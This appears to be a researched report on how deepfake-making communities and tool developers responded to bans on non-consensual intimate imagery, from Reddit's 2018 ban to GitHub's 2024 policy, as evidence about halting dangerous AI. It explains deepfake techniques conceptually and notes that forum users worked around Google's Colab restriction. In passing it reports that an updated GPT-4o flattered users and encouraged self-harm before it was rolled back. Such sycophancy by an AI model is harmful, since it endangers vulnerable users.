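# How deepfake and open image-generation communities responded to bans and filters, and what this suggests about halting dangerous AI

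## The tools, the communities and the question they raise

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording in which AI software shows a real person doing or saying something that never happened. *Cyber Vaccine for Deepfake Immunity* (2023) traces the word, a blend of "deep learning" and "fake", to an anonymous user called "deepfakes" who posted face-swap videos on a social media platform. By December 2017, users of the discussion site Reddit were making fake nude pictures of famous women. Online communities have since built and shared free deepfake tools and, later, their own custom versions of general image models. Some of what they make is art or entertainment, and some is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without their consent. When the person is a child, the image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal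 in most countries to make, hold or share. Platforms, AI developers, payment companies and governments have all tried to stop NCII and CSAM.

### Two ways to make a fake image

A face-swap tool puts one person's face on another person's body in a photo or video. The original kind uses an autoencoder, a neural network in two parts: an encoder, which squeezes a picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from that list. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the arrangement. Two people share one encoder, E, and each has a decoder of their own, D. During training the encoder processes pictures of both people, while each decoder practises rebuilding only one of them. Anna's decoder never has to draw anyone but Anna, so it can store whatever stays the same about her face. That leaves the shared list of numbers to carry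 what changes from picture to picture, mainly expression and pose. To make the swap, the user takes a video frame of Beth, runs it through the encoder, and gives the result to Anna's decoder:

swapped face = D_Anna(E(frame of Beth))

The software produces an image of Anna's face with Beth's expression and at Beth's angle. It blends the face into the rest of the frame, then does the same for the next frame.

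Training takes the most effort, because a finished pair of decoders works only for the two people it was trained on. Each new pair of people requires more pictures and another training run. Early tools of this type also required technical skill. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) notes that only a small number of people could produce such material at the time, and that they mostly targeted female celebrities.

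Text-to-image diffusion models, which became widespread in 2022, start from a written description instead. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) explains that the developer adds random noise to a huge collection of captioned pictures and trains a network to remove it. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time, guided by the user's text, until an image appears that fits the description. Nobody has to train anything for each new picture. A single model can draw whatever its training pictures covered, including nudity if they contained it.

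### Why a released model stays released

OpenAI launched the diffusion model DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares the two releases. OpenAI kept its model on its own servers, filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrity names, and suspended suspicious accounts. Some sexual content got through, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make non-consensual intimate images (NCII) of chosen individuals at scale. Stability AI made Stable Diffusion an open-weight model by publishing its weights, the trained numbers that determine what the model does. Anyone could download it, run it at home and alter it. It came with a separate filter that blocked sexual images after the model had generated them, but users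 could simply remove the filter. The two models also differed in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness. Closed access also doesn't guarantee much on its own, since people misused xAI's closed chatbot Grok on a mass scale in late 2025.

Openness does change whether a developer can reverse a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its chatbot model GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. It could not have done the same if the fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. A host can delete its copy, which makes the model harder to find, but copies on private disks still work, their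 owners can share them, and the developer cannot see how people use them.

Cui and colleagues collected links to custom models that users of an anonymous image board had shared. Nearly all the links to openly sexual models led to a single archive site. Of the models on that site, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once, but all of those were still available to download.

Permanent copies would matter less if each new use required a new base model, the general and costly kind that a company like Stability AI trains. The 2025 International AI Safety Report calls such models "prohibitively expensive for most actors to develop independently" (quoted in O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, *Deep Ignorance*, 2025). Adapting an existing model costs less. Fine-tuning means training it a little further on a small set of new examples, and the cheapest common form produces a LoRA (low-rank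 adaptation) adapter.

The saving is easy to see with some arithmetic. A model's weights sit in large tables. Take one table, W, with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, so a million numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning may adjust all of them. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin tables instead, B with 1,000 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplied together they make a full-sized correction:

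W′ = W + BA

That means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The adapter is a small file that a user loads alongside the base model to add a style, an object or a person. According to Hawkins and colleagues, some creators reported using as few as 20 pictures, and one tutorial promised results in 15 minutes on consumer hardware.

A likeness model is a custom model or adapter for producing images of one real person. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models under the "Celebrity" tag on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, as of December 2024. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and four in five were LoRA adapters. In a closer check of about 2,100 likeness models on Civitai and its larger rival Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. It is harder to say how many of these were used to make NCII. Only 0.2% of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "nude", but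 Civitai's rules already banned sexual depictions of real people, so creators had good reason to leave the tag off.

Even the likeness model is becoming optional. Cui and colleagues describe open video models that animate a single photograph, with no training on the person. A shortage of pictures therefore no longer gives much protection to a classmate or colleague whom someone wants to target.

### From developer to finished image

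Kamachee and colleagues describe how many companies and people may contribute to a single fake image. A few developers, including Stability AI and the Chinese company Alibaba, train base models and release the weights. Hosts such as Hugging Face and Civitai store those weights for download. Far more people fine-tune the models and upload the results to the same hosts, where others download them and modify them again. App makers then put models behind a simple website or chat bot, and the pictures spread through social media, forums and dedicated sites. Anyone with a suitable graphics card and some patience can skip the apps and run the models at home.

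The route has few actors near its start and very many at its end, so Kamachee and colleagues regard developers and hosts as the places where intervention would matter most. These are chokepoints, meaning services or suppliers that many users depend on and few can replace. There are others further along, and *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps eleven kinds of supporting technology, including search engines and payment companies. Ding and colleagues also note that apps that generate fake nudes do not disclose which model they run, and they know of no study that has traced the connection. So nobody can say with much confidence how far pressure on a particular base-model developer would affect the apps.

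### Who takes part

The people that news coverage tends to call "the deepfake community" have quite different aims. Tool developers write the face-swap programs, interfaces and training scripts, and may never make a sexual image. Artists and hobbyists use the same software for illustration, game graphics or fan fiction. Some people make adult content that involves no victim, because it shows invented characters or the maker's own body. Makers of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) are a separate group, and so are the businesses that sell nudification services, which are websites, apps or bots that turn an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude.

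*Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026) gives the best account of these groups, based on interviews with 28 people who make sexual content with AI. Two were sex workers producing more images of themselves. Others wrote erotica, drew art for video games or built commercial platforms, and eight worked in the tech industry. Several had come to these communities by accident. One was annoyed by a general chatbot's safety filter and went looking for a community without one. Another wanted to train a model on a character of their own and found that the most skilled teachers were in the adult groups.

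Mink and colleagues recruited from communities whose rules forbade NCII. Three of the 28 participants still said in their interviews that they had made it, and gave sexual gratification, boredom, status and money as reasons. The sample was small and people have good reason to hide this behaviour, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common it is. It does show that some people who make NCII belong to communities that forbid it, and learn the same techniques there as everyone else. A ban on the techniques would therefore affect all members of these communities, while a ban on NCII alone depends on someone distinguishing it from other uses.

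Skill is spread very unevenly. On the image board that Cui and colleagues studied for 41 days in early 2026, most of the traffic was between requesters, who posted a photo and asked for a fake, and a small core of providers who could make one. The busiest provider produced 780 items. These requesters rely on a provider's ability and goodwill, while customers of a nudification service rely on a business that needs hosting, advertising and a way to take payment. A hobbyist who already has the model weights on disk doesn't depend on any of these.

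### The harm

Sexual deepfakes now affect many people who aren't celebrities. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports on a survey, led by RMIT University, of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Of those surveyed, 7% said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share AI-generated intimate images of them. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) estimates from household surveys in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year.

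Audits and surveys differ on who is targeted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that this material overwhelmingly targets women and girls, and audits of what is online support this. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, checked 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and linked one in 14 of the women to deepfake pornography, compared with one in 500 of the men. In the RMIT survey, however, men reported abuse more than twice as often as women (10.2% against 3.8%), though women described worse effects, including fear for their safety. Audits find only published images, whereas surveys also pick up threats and pictures that never left a private chat.

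Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the items on the image board they studied showed people who were not public figures, which they contrast with 4.7% in earlier research. An increase is believable, given how much easier the tools have become to use, but its size is less so because some of the earlier work studied a marketplace that allowed only celebrity targets.

### The question

Much of the doubt about whether anyone could halt dangerous AI is about the number of groups involved. If many independent groups could build or spread a dangerous capability, bans and pressure might not stop them, and the work might carry on wherever the pressure was weakest. There is no direct record of this, but the fight over sexual deepfakes is a partial substitute because it involves a decentralized crowd, freely copied software and repeated attempts at suppression. Seven of those attempts, from 2018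 to 2026, left enough evidence to study. A ban can fail in one respect and succeed in another, so assessing each attempt means answering four questions rather than just whether it worked.

1. Did the activity move? Displacement means that people carry on elsewhere after a ban, on another site, another host or their own machines.
2. Did the total fall? Users who move may still be fewer than before. This is the hardest of the four to measure, because images that people make at home and keep to themselves leave no public trace.
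3. Did it become harder for newcomers? Friction is added cost, effort, skill or risk that deters some people without making the activity impossible. Kamachee and colleagues expect it to matter a good deal here, since many perpetrators are teenagers with little technical skill. They draw a parallel with online piracy, where one study concluded that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although determined users could still find the copies.
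4. Did the underlying capability keep improving? A ban might clear a website and deter beginners while the software went on getting better, in the same hands or in others. For sexual deepfakes this may seem secondary to the number of victims. For an AI capability that could do great damage the first time anyone used it, it could matter more than the other three.

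## Reddit's 2018 ban on r/deepfakes and the rise of MrDeepFakes

Reddit's ban, the first of the seven attempts, came about two months after the press first reported on deepfakes. The Reddit user "deepfakes" had been posting his face-swap videos to r/CelebFakes, a subreddit (a forum on one topic within Reddit) where people had shared photoshopped nudes of celebrities for years. Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, reported on him in December 2017. A subreddit named after him, r/deepfakes, became the main meeting place for people who wanted to watch such videos or learn to make them. Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) write in *The State of Deepfakes* that he created the subreddit on 2 November 2017, but Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018) says fans created it in the weeks after Motherboard's first report.

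The subreddit had 15,000 members on 25 January, according to The Next Web (2018). Less than two weeks later it had nearly 90,000, or more than 91,000 according to a BBC figure that The Week's *Deepfakes* repeats. Press coverage grew over the same weeks, and the method had become easier to use. Anyone who could install a program called FakeApp and supply the pictures could make face swaps, though a brief clip still took eight to twelve hours to process, according to Dazed's *The crackdown on AI assisted fake porn is starting*.

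### The bans of early 2018

The chat service Discord and the video host Gfycat acted first, in late January. Gfycat's decision mattered because members of r/deepfakes posted links to videos they had uploaded to outside hosts, and Vice's *AI-Generated Fake Porn Makers Have Been Kicked Off Their Favorite Host* describes Gfycat as the most popular of these. Both companies relied on existing rules. Sophos, a security company, reported that Gfycat used a clause allowing it to delete anything it found "objectionable", and that Discord cited its policy against revenge porn. Twitter and Pornhub announced bans within days. Some members thought Reddit would leave them alone because it held only the links, but others were already looking for new hosts.

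Reddit closed r/deepfakes on 7 February 2018. The same day, it split its rule on sexual content into two, one about minors and one about "involuntary pornography". PC Gamer's *Reddit bans 'Deepfakes' subreddit, the home of the fake Witcher porn* quotes the second, which covered nude or sexual images posted without the person's permission, "including depictions that have been faked". The rule also banned posting someone's picture to request a fake. Reddit applied it to older communities too, closing r/CelebFakes and a similar forum for fakes of YouTube personalities.

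Reddit left up three offshoots that carried no pornography: r/FakeApp, r/videofakes and r/SFWdeepfakes (for "safe for work"). It had banned a kind of image and the communities built around it, but people could still discuss the software on the site, and the new rule didn't stop them from using it elsewhere.

### Where the users went

On the day of the ban, Vice reported that deepfake makers had already opened new Discord channels and websites. *Analyzing the Commoditization of Deepfakes* (Volkert and Ajder, 2020) describes two main routes out of the subreddit. Hobbyists interested in the technique went to GitHub, where programmers share code, and to Discord and the remaining subreddits. People who wanted pornography went to Voat, a Reddit-like site with far looser moderation, to the messaging app Telegram and to closed forums.

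In 2019, Ajder and colleagues found 20 communities devoted to making deepfakes, including some on the message boards 4chan and 8chan. The 13 that published membership figures listed a total of 95,791 members. That is slightly more than r/deepfakes had at its peak, but the total counts people once for each community they joined, and many accounts may have been inactive.

Several of the new places did not last. In August 2018 a member of the MrDeepFakes forum, which had survived, complained that another deepfake site had just closed, and wrote that after the earlier bans "the community lost a lot of its members". *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) quotes the post and dates the forum's oldest message to 15 February 2018, eight days after Reddit's ban. MrDeepFakes was a privately owned website with a video library of non-consensual intimate imagery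 (NCII), mostly of celebrities, and a forum where members asked for help, swapped materials and ordered videos.

### A smaller forum, organized around technical help

Timmerman and colleagues compared the forum with the subreddit it had replaced. They scraped the text of the forum's public posts from February 2018 to August 2021, collecting over 26,000 posts from almost 4,000 accounts. For r/deepfakes they relied on Pushshift, a Reddit archive that had kept about 1,250 threads from mid-December 2017 until the ban. The archive lacked the comments from the final month but recorded how many each thread had received, so the researchers could still estimate how busy the subreddit had been.

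From January 2020 to August 2021, the MrDeepFakes forum averaged 724.5 posts a month, about 9.5% of the number on r/deepfakes in January 2018, the subreddit's busiest month. This apparent drop is the best evidence that the ban shrank the community. But January 2018 was the height of a craze, and posting might have declined even without the ban. The figure also omits everyone who had moved to Telegram, Voat or Discord, and it counts forum posts, not the videos that people made or watched.

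Technical help was the largest topic on both forums, accounting for 49% of threads on r/deepfakes and 42% on MrDeepFakes, where it also drew 60% of the replies. Members asked about software errors, graphics cards and how to prepare pictures for training. Nearly 93% of those who posted did so ten times or fewer, and 78% kept to one type of topic, so the typical member probably came with a particular problem or request and didn't stay long.

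Many of them may have come through DeepFaceLab, a free face-swap tool. Timmerman and colleagues sampled 30 deepfake tutorials on YouTube and found that 17 linked directly to the GitHub page of DeepFaceLab or its sister program, DeepFaceLive. The DeepFaceLab page linked to MrDeepFakes eight times, recommending it for technical help and discussion. Beginners would have found little help elsewhere. Stack Overflow, the usual site for programming questions, had 15 questions about the tool, only six of which had answers. Someone who wanted to put a friend's face into a film scene could therefore get from a YouTube tutorial to a forum attached to a library of NCII in two clicks.

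Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, also found links between the forum and DeepFaceLab. The tool's maintainer appeared to be an active member, with a "Developer" badge on his account. Several people who co-wrote the academic paper on the tool also seemed to be members, some of them staff or administrators. The forum's main guide to DeepFaceLab had about two million views.

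The bans also affected how members regarded outsiders. Four researchers on Timmerman's team read 148 general discussion threads and sorted the opinions in them by theme. Members expected any outside platform to remove them eventually. One wrote that a Discord server would probably get banned "even if it's SFW". They advised each other on hiding their identities and warned each other about journalists, although a few wanted more coverage, arguing that the press had brought in the crowds of 2018. When the researchers advertised paid interviews, more than 250 people viewed the notice, but two replied and one took part. Members disagreed about the ethics, and a vocal group held that making sexual deepfakes without consent was wrong.

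Timmerman and colleagues conclude that a blanket ban can backfire. They argue that by removing the technical help along with the pornography, the platforms sent people with harmless aims to learn on a forum where the demand was for NCII. On that forum, 98.5% of deepfake requests were for sexual material.

Timmerman and colleagues' account of the beginner's route is convincing, but it is less clear that the ban created it. The subreddit had already put technical questions and sexual requests in a single feed. Reddit also left r/SFWdeepfakes open, and much of the technical talk on MrDeepFakes would have been acceptable there. Timmerman and colleagues note this but leave open why people preferred MrDeepFakes. People may have distrusted Reddit, or they may have followed DeepFaceLab's eight links to MrDeepFakes, which a developer chose to include.

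### What the site became

Money played almost no part in r/deepfakes. Timmerman and colleagues found 14 offers to pay for a deepfake in the subreddit's two months, or seven a month. In August 2021 alone, users started 70 threads in MrDeepFakes' section for paid requests.

Han and colleagues collected the site's public pages in October and November 2023, recording video descriptions without downloading any videos or contacting members. By then the library held 42,986 videos with more than 1.5 billion total views, and the forum had about 611,000 public profiles. The site attracted relatively few people in the first years after Reddit's ban and took off in 2021, when Google searches for deepfakes also rose sharply. It continued to grow until it closed in May 2025. *Ontario pharmacist is behind notorious AI-generated porn site* (Patriquin, 2025) reports that it had more than 650,000 users and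 two billion views when it closed.

Reports give different numbers of creators, mainly because they count different groups. The site had hundreds of thousands of accounts, but Han and colleagues found that only 1,880 users had uploaded at least one video, and 657 of them accounted for over 95% of the library. The site had also approved 488 "verified" creators, who had to show that they made their own videos and could then sell downloads and skip the moderators' checks. Only 55 of them had publicly answered a request.

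The forum contained 830 paid requests and 411 unpaid ones. Almost 95% of the paid requests drew a reply, typically within 16 hours, and one seller had responded to 531 requests. Because most bargaining took place in private messages, Han and colleagues found only 58 posts that named a price, so their average of $87.50 per video is a rough guide. The lowest offer was $1 for a one-minute clip. The highest price, $1,500, was a moderator's estimate for a scene that he thought AI could not produce and a film-effects professional would have to make by hand. Moderators advised buyers to distrust anything under about $50. By 2023, people were using apps for the cheap end of the trade, and the forum's sellers offered work that the apps did badly.

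The researchers looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often in the videos and found that 95.3% were women. Over half were actors, about a third were American, and 11% were Korean, many of them pop singers. The site's rules allowed videos only of celebrities, defined by follower counts, such as 100,000 on Instagram. Yet 271 of the 1,942 fell far below these minimums, and 29 had no online presence that the researchers could find. Two uploaders had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters with little or no following.

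Some buyers requested videos of people they knew. In one thread, a man asked for a video of someone he described as his partner, supplied a few photos, and later thanked the seller for the result. Moderators did not remove the request. They were also lax about the site's ban on scenes of rape, abuse and humiliation. A search for such terms returned 1,017 videos. The owner of a dedicated site could set his own rules, and nobody above him checked whether he enforced them.

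Members gave newcomers a good deal of help. Accounts less than 45 days old asked 39% of the questions. Four in five questions were answered, half of those within 3.4 hours. Members also shared "facesets", which were cleaned collections of pictures of one person. The forum's guides recommended 3,000 to 15,000 pictures for a convincing video, so a ready-made faceset saved much of the work.

### What the ban achieved

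Reddit removed a community that was gaining tens of thousands of subscribers a week, and other large platforms also kept out most of the material. In 2019 Ajder and colleagues found 13,254 pornographic deepfake videos on dedicated sites and only 802 on mainstream pornography sites. Excluding the material benefited those platforms, and perhaps people who might otherwise have come across a video of themselves on them. It also meant that the makers now gathered on sites whose owners wanted them.

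We don't know whether the ban reduced the number of deepfake videos being made, because nobody counted them before February 2018. Ajder and colleagues report 7,964 deepfake videos of all kinds online in December 2018 and 14,678 about seven months later, an increase of roughly 960 a month. If the first 7,964 had all appeared over the previous twelve months, the earlier rate was about 660 a month. Output was apparently still rising a year after the bans, unless the researchers had become better at finding videos. But it might have risen faster if r/deepfakes had stayed open, since the subreddit had grown sixfold in its last two weeks.

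A researcher who watched only MrDeepFakes, the best-known site, would have missed a large share of deepfake activity. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, compared it with two other sites, which they leave unnamed. In the sections that carried fakes, one had 12,151 contributors and the other 10,160, compared with 1,880 on MrDeepFakes. The comparison is loose, because the counts come from different years and one of the sections also included ordinary pictures of celebrities.

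It is also hard to blame Reddit for what MrDeepFakes became, because the site stayed quiet for three years and boomed only when interest in deepfakes was rising generally. The ban gave the site its first members and its reason to exist, but better tools and wider publicity probably explain more of its later size. It is just as possible that the quiet years were the ban's main benefit, because casual Reddit users could no longer come across the community and join it with a click.

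The ban took away a meeting place but did little to make deepfakes harder to produce, and members soon had another forum with better guides. A later restriction by Google had a more visible effect. Many forum members trained their models on Colab, a Google service that lends out powerful computers, partly for free. In May 2022 Google banned deepfake training there, and within a month members were reporting interrupted sessions and asking for alternatives. Some found ways around the ban and began sharing them privately so that Google would not notice. Han and colleagues judge that changes of this kind don't end the abuse but make it harder and more expensive, perhaps enough to turn away people with less money or skill. But their evidence is a set of forum posts, and they did not measure how many people gave up.

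The threat of legal action may have mattered more to the people running the site. In February 2024 members asked the staff what they would do if the United States banned deepfakes. One answered, "I could finally do something else with my life", and added that he would not feel bad about quitting. Other members had told each other for years that laws would achieve little, because the software was open source and still had active developers.

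Development of deepfake software continued. According to Ajder and colleagues, the original "deepfakes" user's code reached GitHub, where programmers made forks (copies they developed independently) and improved its quality and ease of use. By 2023, forum members had linked to 141 software repositories, including research code from 43 academic papers, six of them published that year. Some of the newer tools needed only one photograph of the target.

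## How face-swap developers responded, and the withdrawal of DeepNude

Reddit's ban scattered the audience for deepfakes, but the people who wrote the software could carry on. According to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, the code behind most amateur deepfakes in 2019 came from eight repositories, or project folders, on GitHub. Over the next few years, some developers tried refusing to help certain users, building restrictions into their programs or stopping work, and GitHub tried removing code.

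### What the Faceswap developers felt responsible for

Faceswap is a free face-swap tool that began in December 2017 as a copy of the original code from Reddit and was later rewritten under new leaders. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed eleven members of a project. They don't name it, but its history and published rules match Faceswap's. The interviewees included developers, testers, moderators and users. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, and the typical interviewee had programmed for seven years and worked with AI for two. The researchers picked the project because it had taken a public stand on ethics, so its members had probably thought about misuse more than most developers.

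Members generally disapproved of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), though some saw little wrong with making it as long as nobody shared it. They felt less responsible for what strangers did with the program. One said that blaming the project was like blaming "the people that make the paint and the canvas", and several compared the program to Photoshop.

They also believed that their licence prevented them from restricting misuse. Faceswap uses the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone run, change and pass on the code, and requires anyone who publishes a modified version to do so on the same terms. Free-software advocates call the right to run a program for any purpose "Freedom 0". A leader told the interviewers that because of it "we can't do anything about" misuse, and another member said the licence had "no takesies-backsies". He was largely correct, because changing the licence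 would have required the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. But Widder and colleagues point out that the leader who regretted having no control had helped to choose the licence.

A stricter licence might not have achieved much by itself. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) reports that the Free Software Foundation opposes even a clause against torture, arguing that nobody could enforce it and that users could not keep track of the terms if every developer banned whatever they objected to. Someone making NCII at home would also be unlikely to read the terms. But a licence can give a host a reason to act. Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating model marketplaces* (2024) describes how Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping singing, citing the underlying software's licence, which prohibited political uses. A clause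 against NCII might have given GitHub a similar reason to act against modified versions of Faceswap.

The leaders had considered building in a filter to block pornography, or a watermark to identify the output as fake. They decided against a filter because anyone could delete it from open code, and because one leader expected that users would then move to a fork whose community had no ethical rules. Another member disputed the first reason, saying that people who wanted pornography "just want the end result" and that a filter would stop many of them, though not the very good programmers. Nobody tested who was right. The worry about a fork was reasonable, because such a community could already gather on MrDeepFakes. But the argument about easy removal holds only for people able and willing to edit the code, and the leaders, who had answered beginners' questions, should have known how few of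 their users that was.

All this rested on a belief that deepfakes would spread whatever the project did. Members listed rival programs that would take its place. One leader thought that someone had probably used the software to try to influence an election, but said that the person would otherwise have found another app. He also said that the technology was going to come about "whether or not I participated". Some members argued that more deepfakes would do good by teaching people to distrust video. That distrust may help against political hoaxes, but it does little for a victim of NCII, because a sexual image can humiliate her even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

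### Refusing to help

The members could still withhold their own time. Faceswap was hard to use, so beginners went for help to its message board and its Discord server, where more than 500 people were often online at once. The rules there banned any discussion of sexual material, including consensual pornography, and moderators expelled people who asked for help with it. One leader explained that he wasn't going to spend his time finding out whether someone asking for help had their wife in mind or a neighbour's 12-year-old daughter.

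Faceswap's developers wrote on an early version of their project page that the program was "not for creating porn" and not for changing faces without consent. By 2023 they had changed "porn" to "inappropriate content". In a later copy of the page, they also wrote that many of them never made videos and "just tinker with the code to see what it does".

Refusal worked only on people who admitted what they were doing. "They're not going to tell us," one leader said. He sometimes learned of pornographic uses anyway from crash reports the program sent back, but he tried not to read those details because the reports helped him fix bugs. He conceded that one could argue for banning those users on the spot, but he put improving the software first.

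Conscience explains only part of the project's strictness. After press coverage linked it to NCII, Google dropped it from search results, Discord banned some of its members, and GitHub put the code behind a login wall. Gorwa and Veale date the wall to 2018 and its removal to 2019. One leader told Widder and colleagues that the public statements were a response to these measures. He had also cleared pornographic images out of old discussion threads and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would lift the wall. GitHub accounts are free, so the wall can't have kept out many determined users. But the leaders wanted people to be able to find the project, so the wall made them change how they ran it.

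Individuals also cared about their reputations. Gorwa and Veale, drawing on a 2020 study by Rachel Winter and Anastasia Salter, report that some developers created anonymous second accounts to contribute to Faceswap. That is unusual on GitHub, where programmers normally want credit for work on a project with tens of thousands of admirers. Professional deepfake artists had begun to call their work "synthetic media", and one participant said the stigma was much of why they were hostile to newcomers who asked about pornography.

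### DeepFaceLab made the opposite choice

DeepFaceLab did the same job as Faceswap, but its developers sent users to MrDeepFakes for support. Their project page called the site "the biggest NSFW English community", according to Vice's *It Takes 2 Clicks to Get From ‘Deep Tom Cruise’ to Vile*. One developer told Vice, "How people use that tool is not our responsibility." Yet Vice had seen chats in which he solved problems for users who were plainly making NCII. When asked why the links to the forum stayed up, he said its members had put together the most complete guide over years. The developers and the forum's members had come to depend on each other, since the members needed the code and taught others to use it without pay.

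DeepFaceLab's users adapted to each platform's rules. Discord prohibits deepfake pornography and regularly closed servers that shared it, so people on DeepFaceLab's Discord server kept explicit material out of sight, although they still linked to MrDeepFakes dozens of times. Telegram had no such rule, and on the project's Telegram channel, from which the Discord server had grown, people posted their attempts openly and offered to make videos for cryptocurrency. This suggests that a platform's rules can change what people post there without changing what they make.

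The leaders of the stricter project thought this was unfair. They told Widder and colleagues that a competitor linked directly to a pornography site, yet apparently faced none of the restrictions GitHub had placed on their project. The researchers add that it isn't clear whether the stricter project had broken GitHub's rules. Early enforcement therefore seems to have depended more on bad publicity than on conduct.

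It is hard to know how much NCII each program produced. DeepFaceLab's developers claimed that it accounted for more than 95% of deepfake videos, a figure that Vice could not verify. If that is roughly right, Faceswap's rules applied to only a small share of deepfake videos. On GitHub, though, the two were about equally popular. RepositoryStats' *deepfakes / faceswap* shows 53,371 "stars" (a kind of bookmark) for Faceswap in early 2025, while Ecosyste.ms recorded 46,283 for DeepFaceLab in July 2024. So a face-swap project could ban sexual material and still attract a large following.

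### DeepNude

Both programs took patience to use, but DeepNude, a desktop app, turned a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude in about 30 seconds. Its makers had trained it only on pictures of women, and it could not produce fake nudes of men. The website opened on 23 June 2019. Ajder and colleagues describe a free version, which put a large watermark over the result, and a $50 version, which left only a small stamp reading "fake".

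Motherboard reported on DeepNude on 26 June. Its creator, an anonymous programmer who used the name Alberto, withdrew it the next day (Cole, 2019, *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline*). He and his team said they withdrew it because unexpectedly heavy traffic had knocked their servers offline and because they now thought misuse was too likely. They wrote, "We don't want to make money this way" (BBC, *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*).

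The critical coverage that led to the withdrawal also publicized the app. The app's makers counted 545,162 visits to its site in June, and Ajder and colleagues think most of them came in the 24 hours after the report. Some of those visitors now had a working copy. AFP's *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019) quotes a tweet about this problem from a group that campaigns against image-based abuse: "If only there were a way to disable all the versions out there".

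After DeepNude's withdrawal, people repackaged the app and shared it on file-sharing networks and code sites. Programmers worked out how its core model functioned and posted a version on GitHub without the simple interface. Two new websites advertised an improved DeepNude, at prices from $1 a photo to $20 for a month's unlimited use. In July, a 27-year-old woman in Singapore discovered that someone had turned an ordinary picture of her into a nude and posted it on a sex forum, which Poynter (2019) connects to this kind of app.

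DeepNude's creators also went back on their withdrawal. According to MobyGeek's *GitHub Bans Copies Of DeepNude, The App Used To Undresses Women*, the team uploaded the core algorithm to GitHub, which later removed their repository along with others. MobyGeek is a minor site, so that detail needs some caution. The creators' sale of the app is better documented. On 19 July, about three weeks after saying that they did not want to make money this way, they listed DeepNude on an online marketplace for $30,000, and Ajder and colleagues report that an anonymous buyer bought it.

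DeepNude's creators withdrew the program only after thousands of people had used it, and then sold it. The episode is therefore a poor test of whether a developer's change of heart achieves anything, though people often cite it as proof that it doesn't. It does show how little a seller can recall once customers have the software on their own machines. Later businesses kept control of the model by running it on a server and selling access through websites and chat bots. Ten of the largest such websites drew more than 10 million visits in October 2025, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025).

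### GitHub's changing rules

GitHub removed copies of DeepNude by 9 July 2019, within two weeks of the withdrawal, after users flagged them. It relied on its ban on "sexually obscene content", which was an awkward fit because the repositories held code and a trained model rather than pictures. Gorwa and Veale argue that GitHub's policy did not distinguish content from the potential to generate it. Enforcement was also patchy, and Gorwa and Veale still found several DeepNude imitations on the site in autumn 2023.

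GitHub had reasons to be cautious about banning deepfake software. In 2021 it deleted demonstration code for an attack on Microsoft's email software, and security researchers protested that they needed such code for defence. GitHub settled on a narrow rule against using its servers to deliver malware in an active attack. A broad deepfake ban would have raised the same complaint from film-makers and detection researchers.

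On 2 May 2023 the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American advocacy group, placed GitHub on its annual "Dirty Dozen" list of companies it accuses of profiting from sexual abuse. Its complaint called GitHub "a hotbed of sexual deepfake repositories" (quoted in The Christian Post, *Twitter, eBay, Instagram make ‘Dirty Dozen List’ of businesses profiting off sexual*). The following spring NCOSE (2024) wrote to the heads of GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, that nothing substantial had changed. It put GitHub on the list again on 10 April.

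Eight days later GitHub published *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024). The draft would ban projects "designed for" making NCII with synthetic media, and those that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" such use. GitHub invited comments, and at least one user responded much as the Faceswap members had, writing that people who wanted deepfakes would find them elsewhere and that nobody bans kitchen knives. The rule took effect in May. The timing suggests the campaign had some influence, though GitHub may already have been preparing the change.

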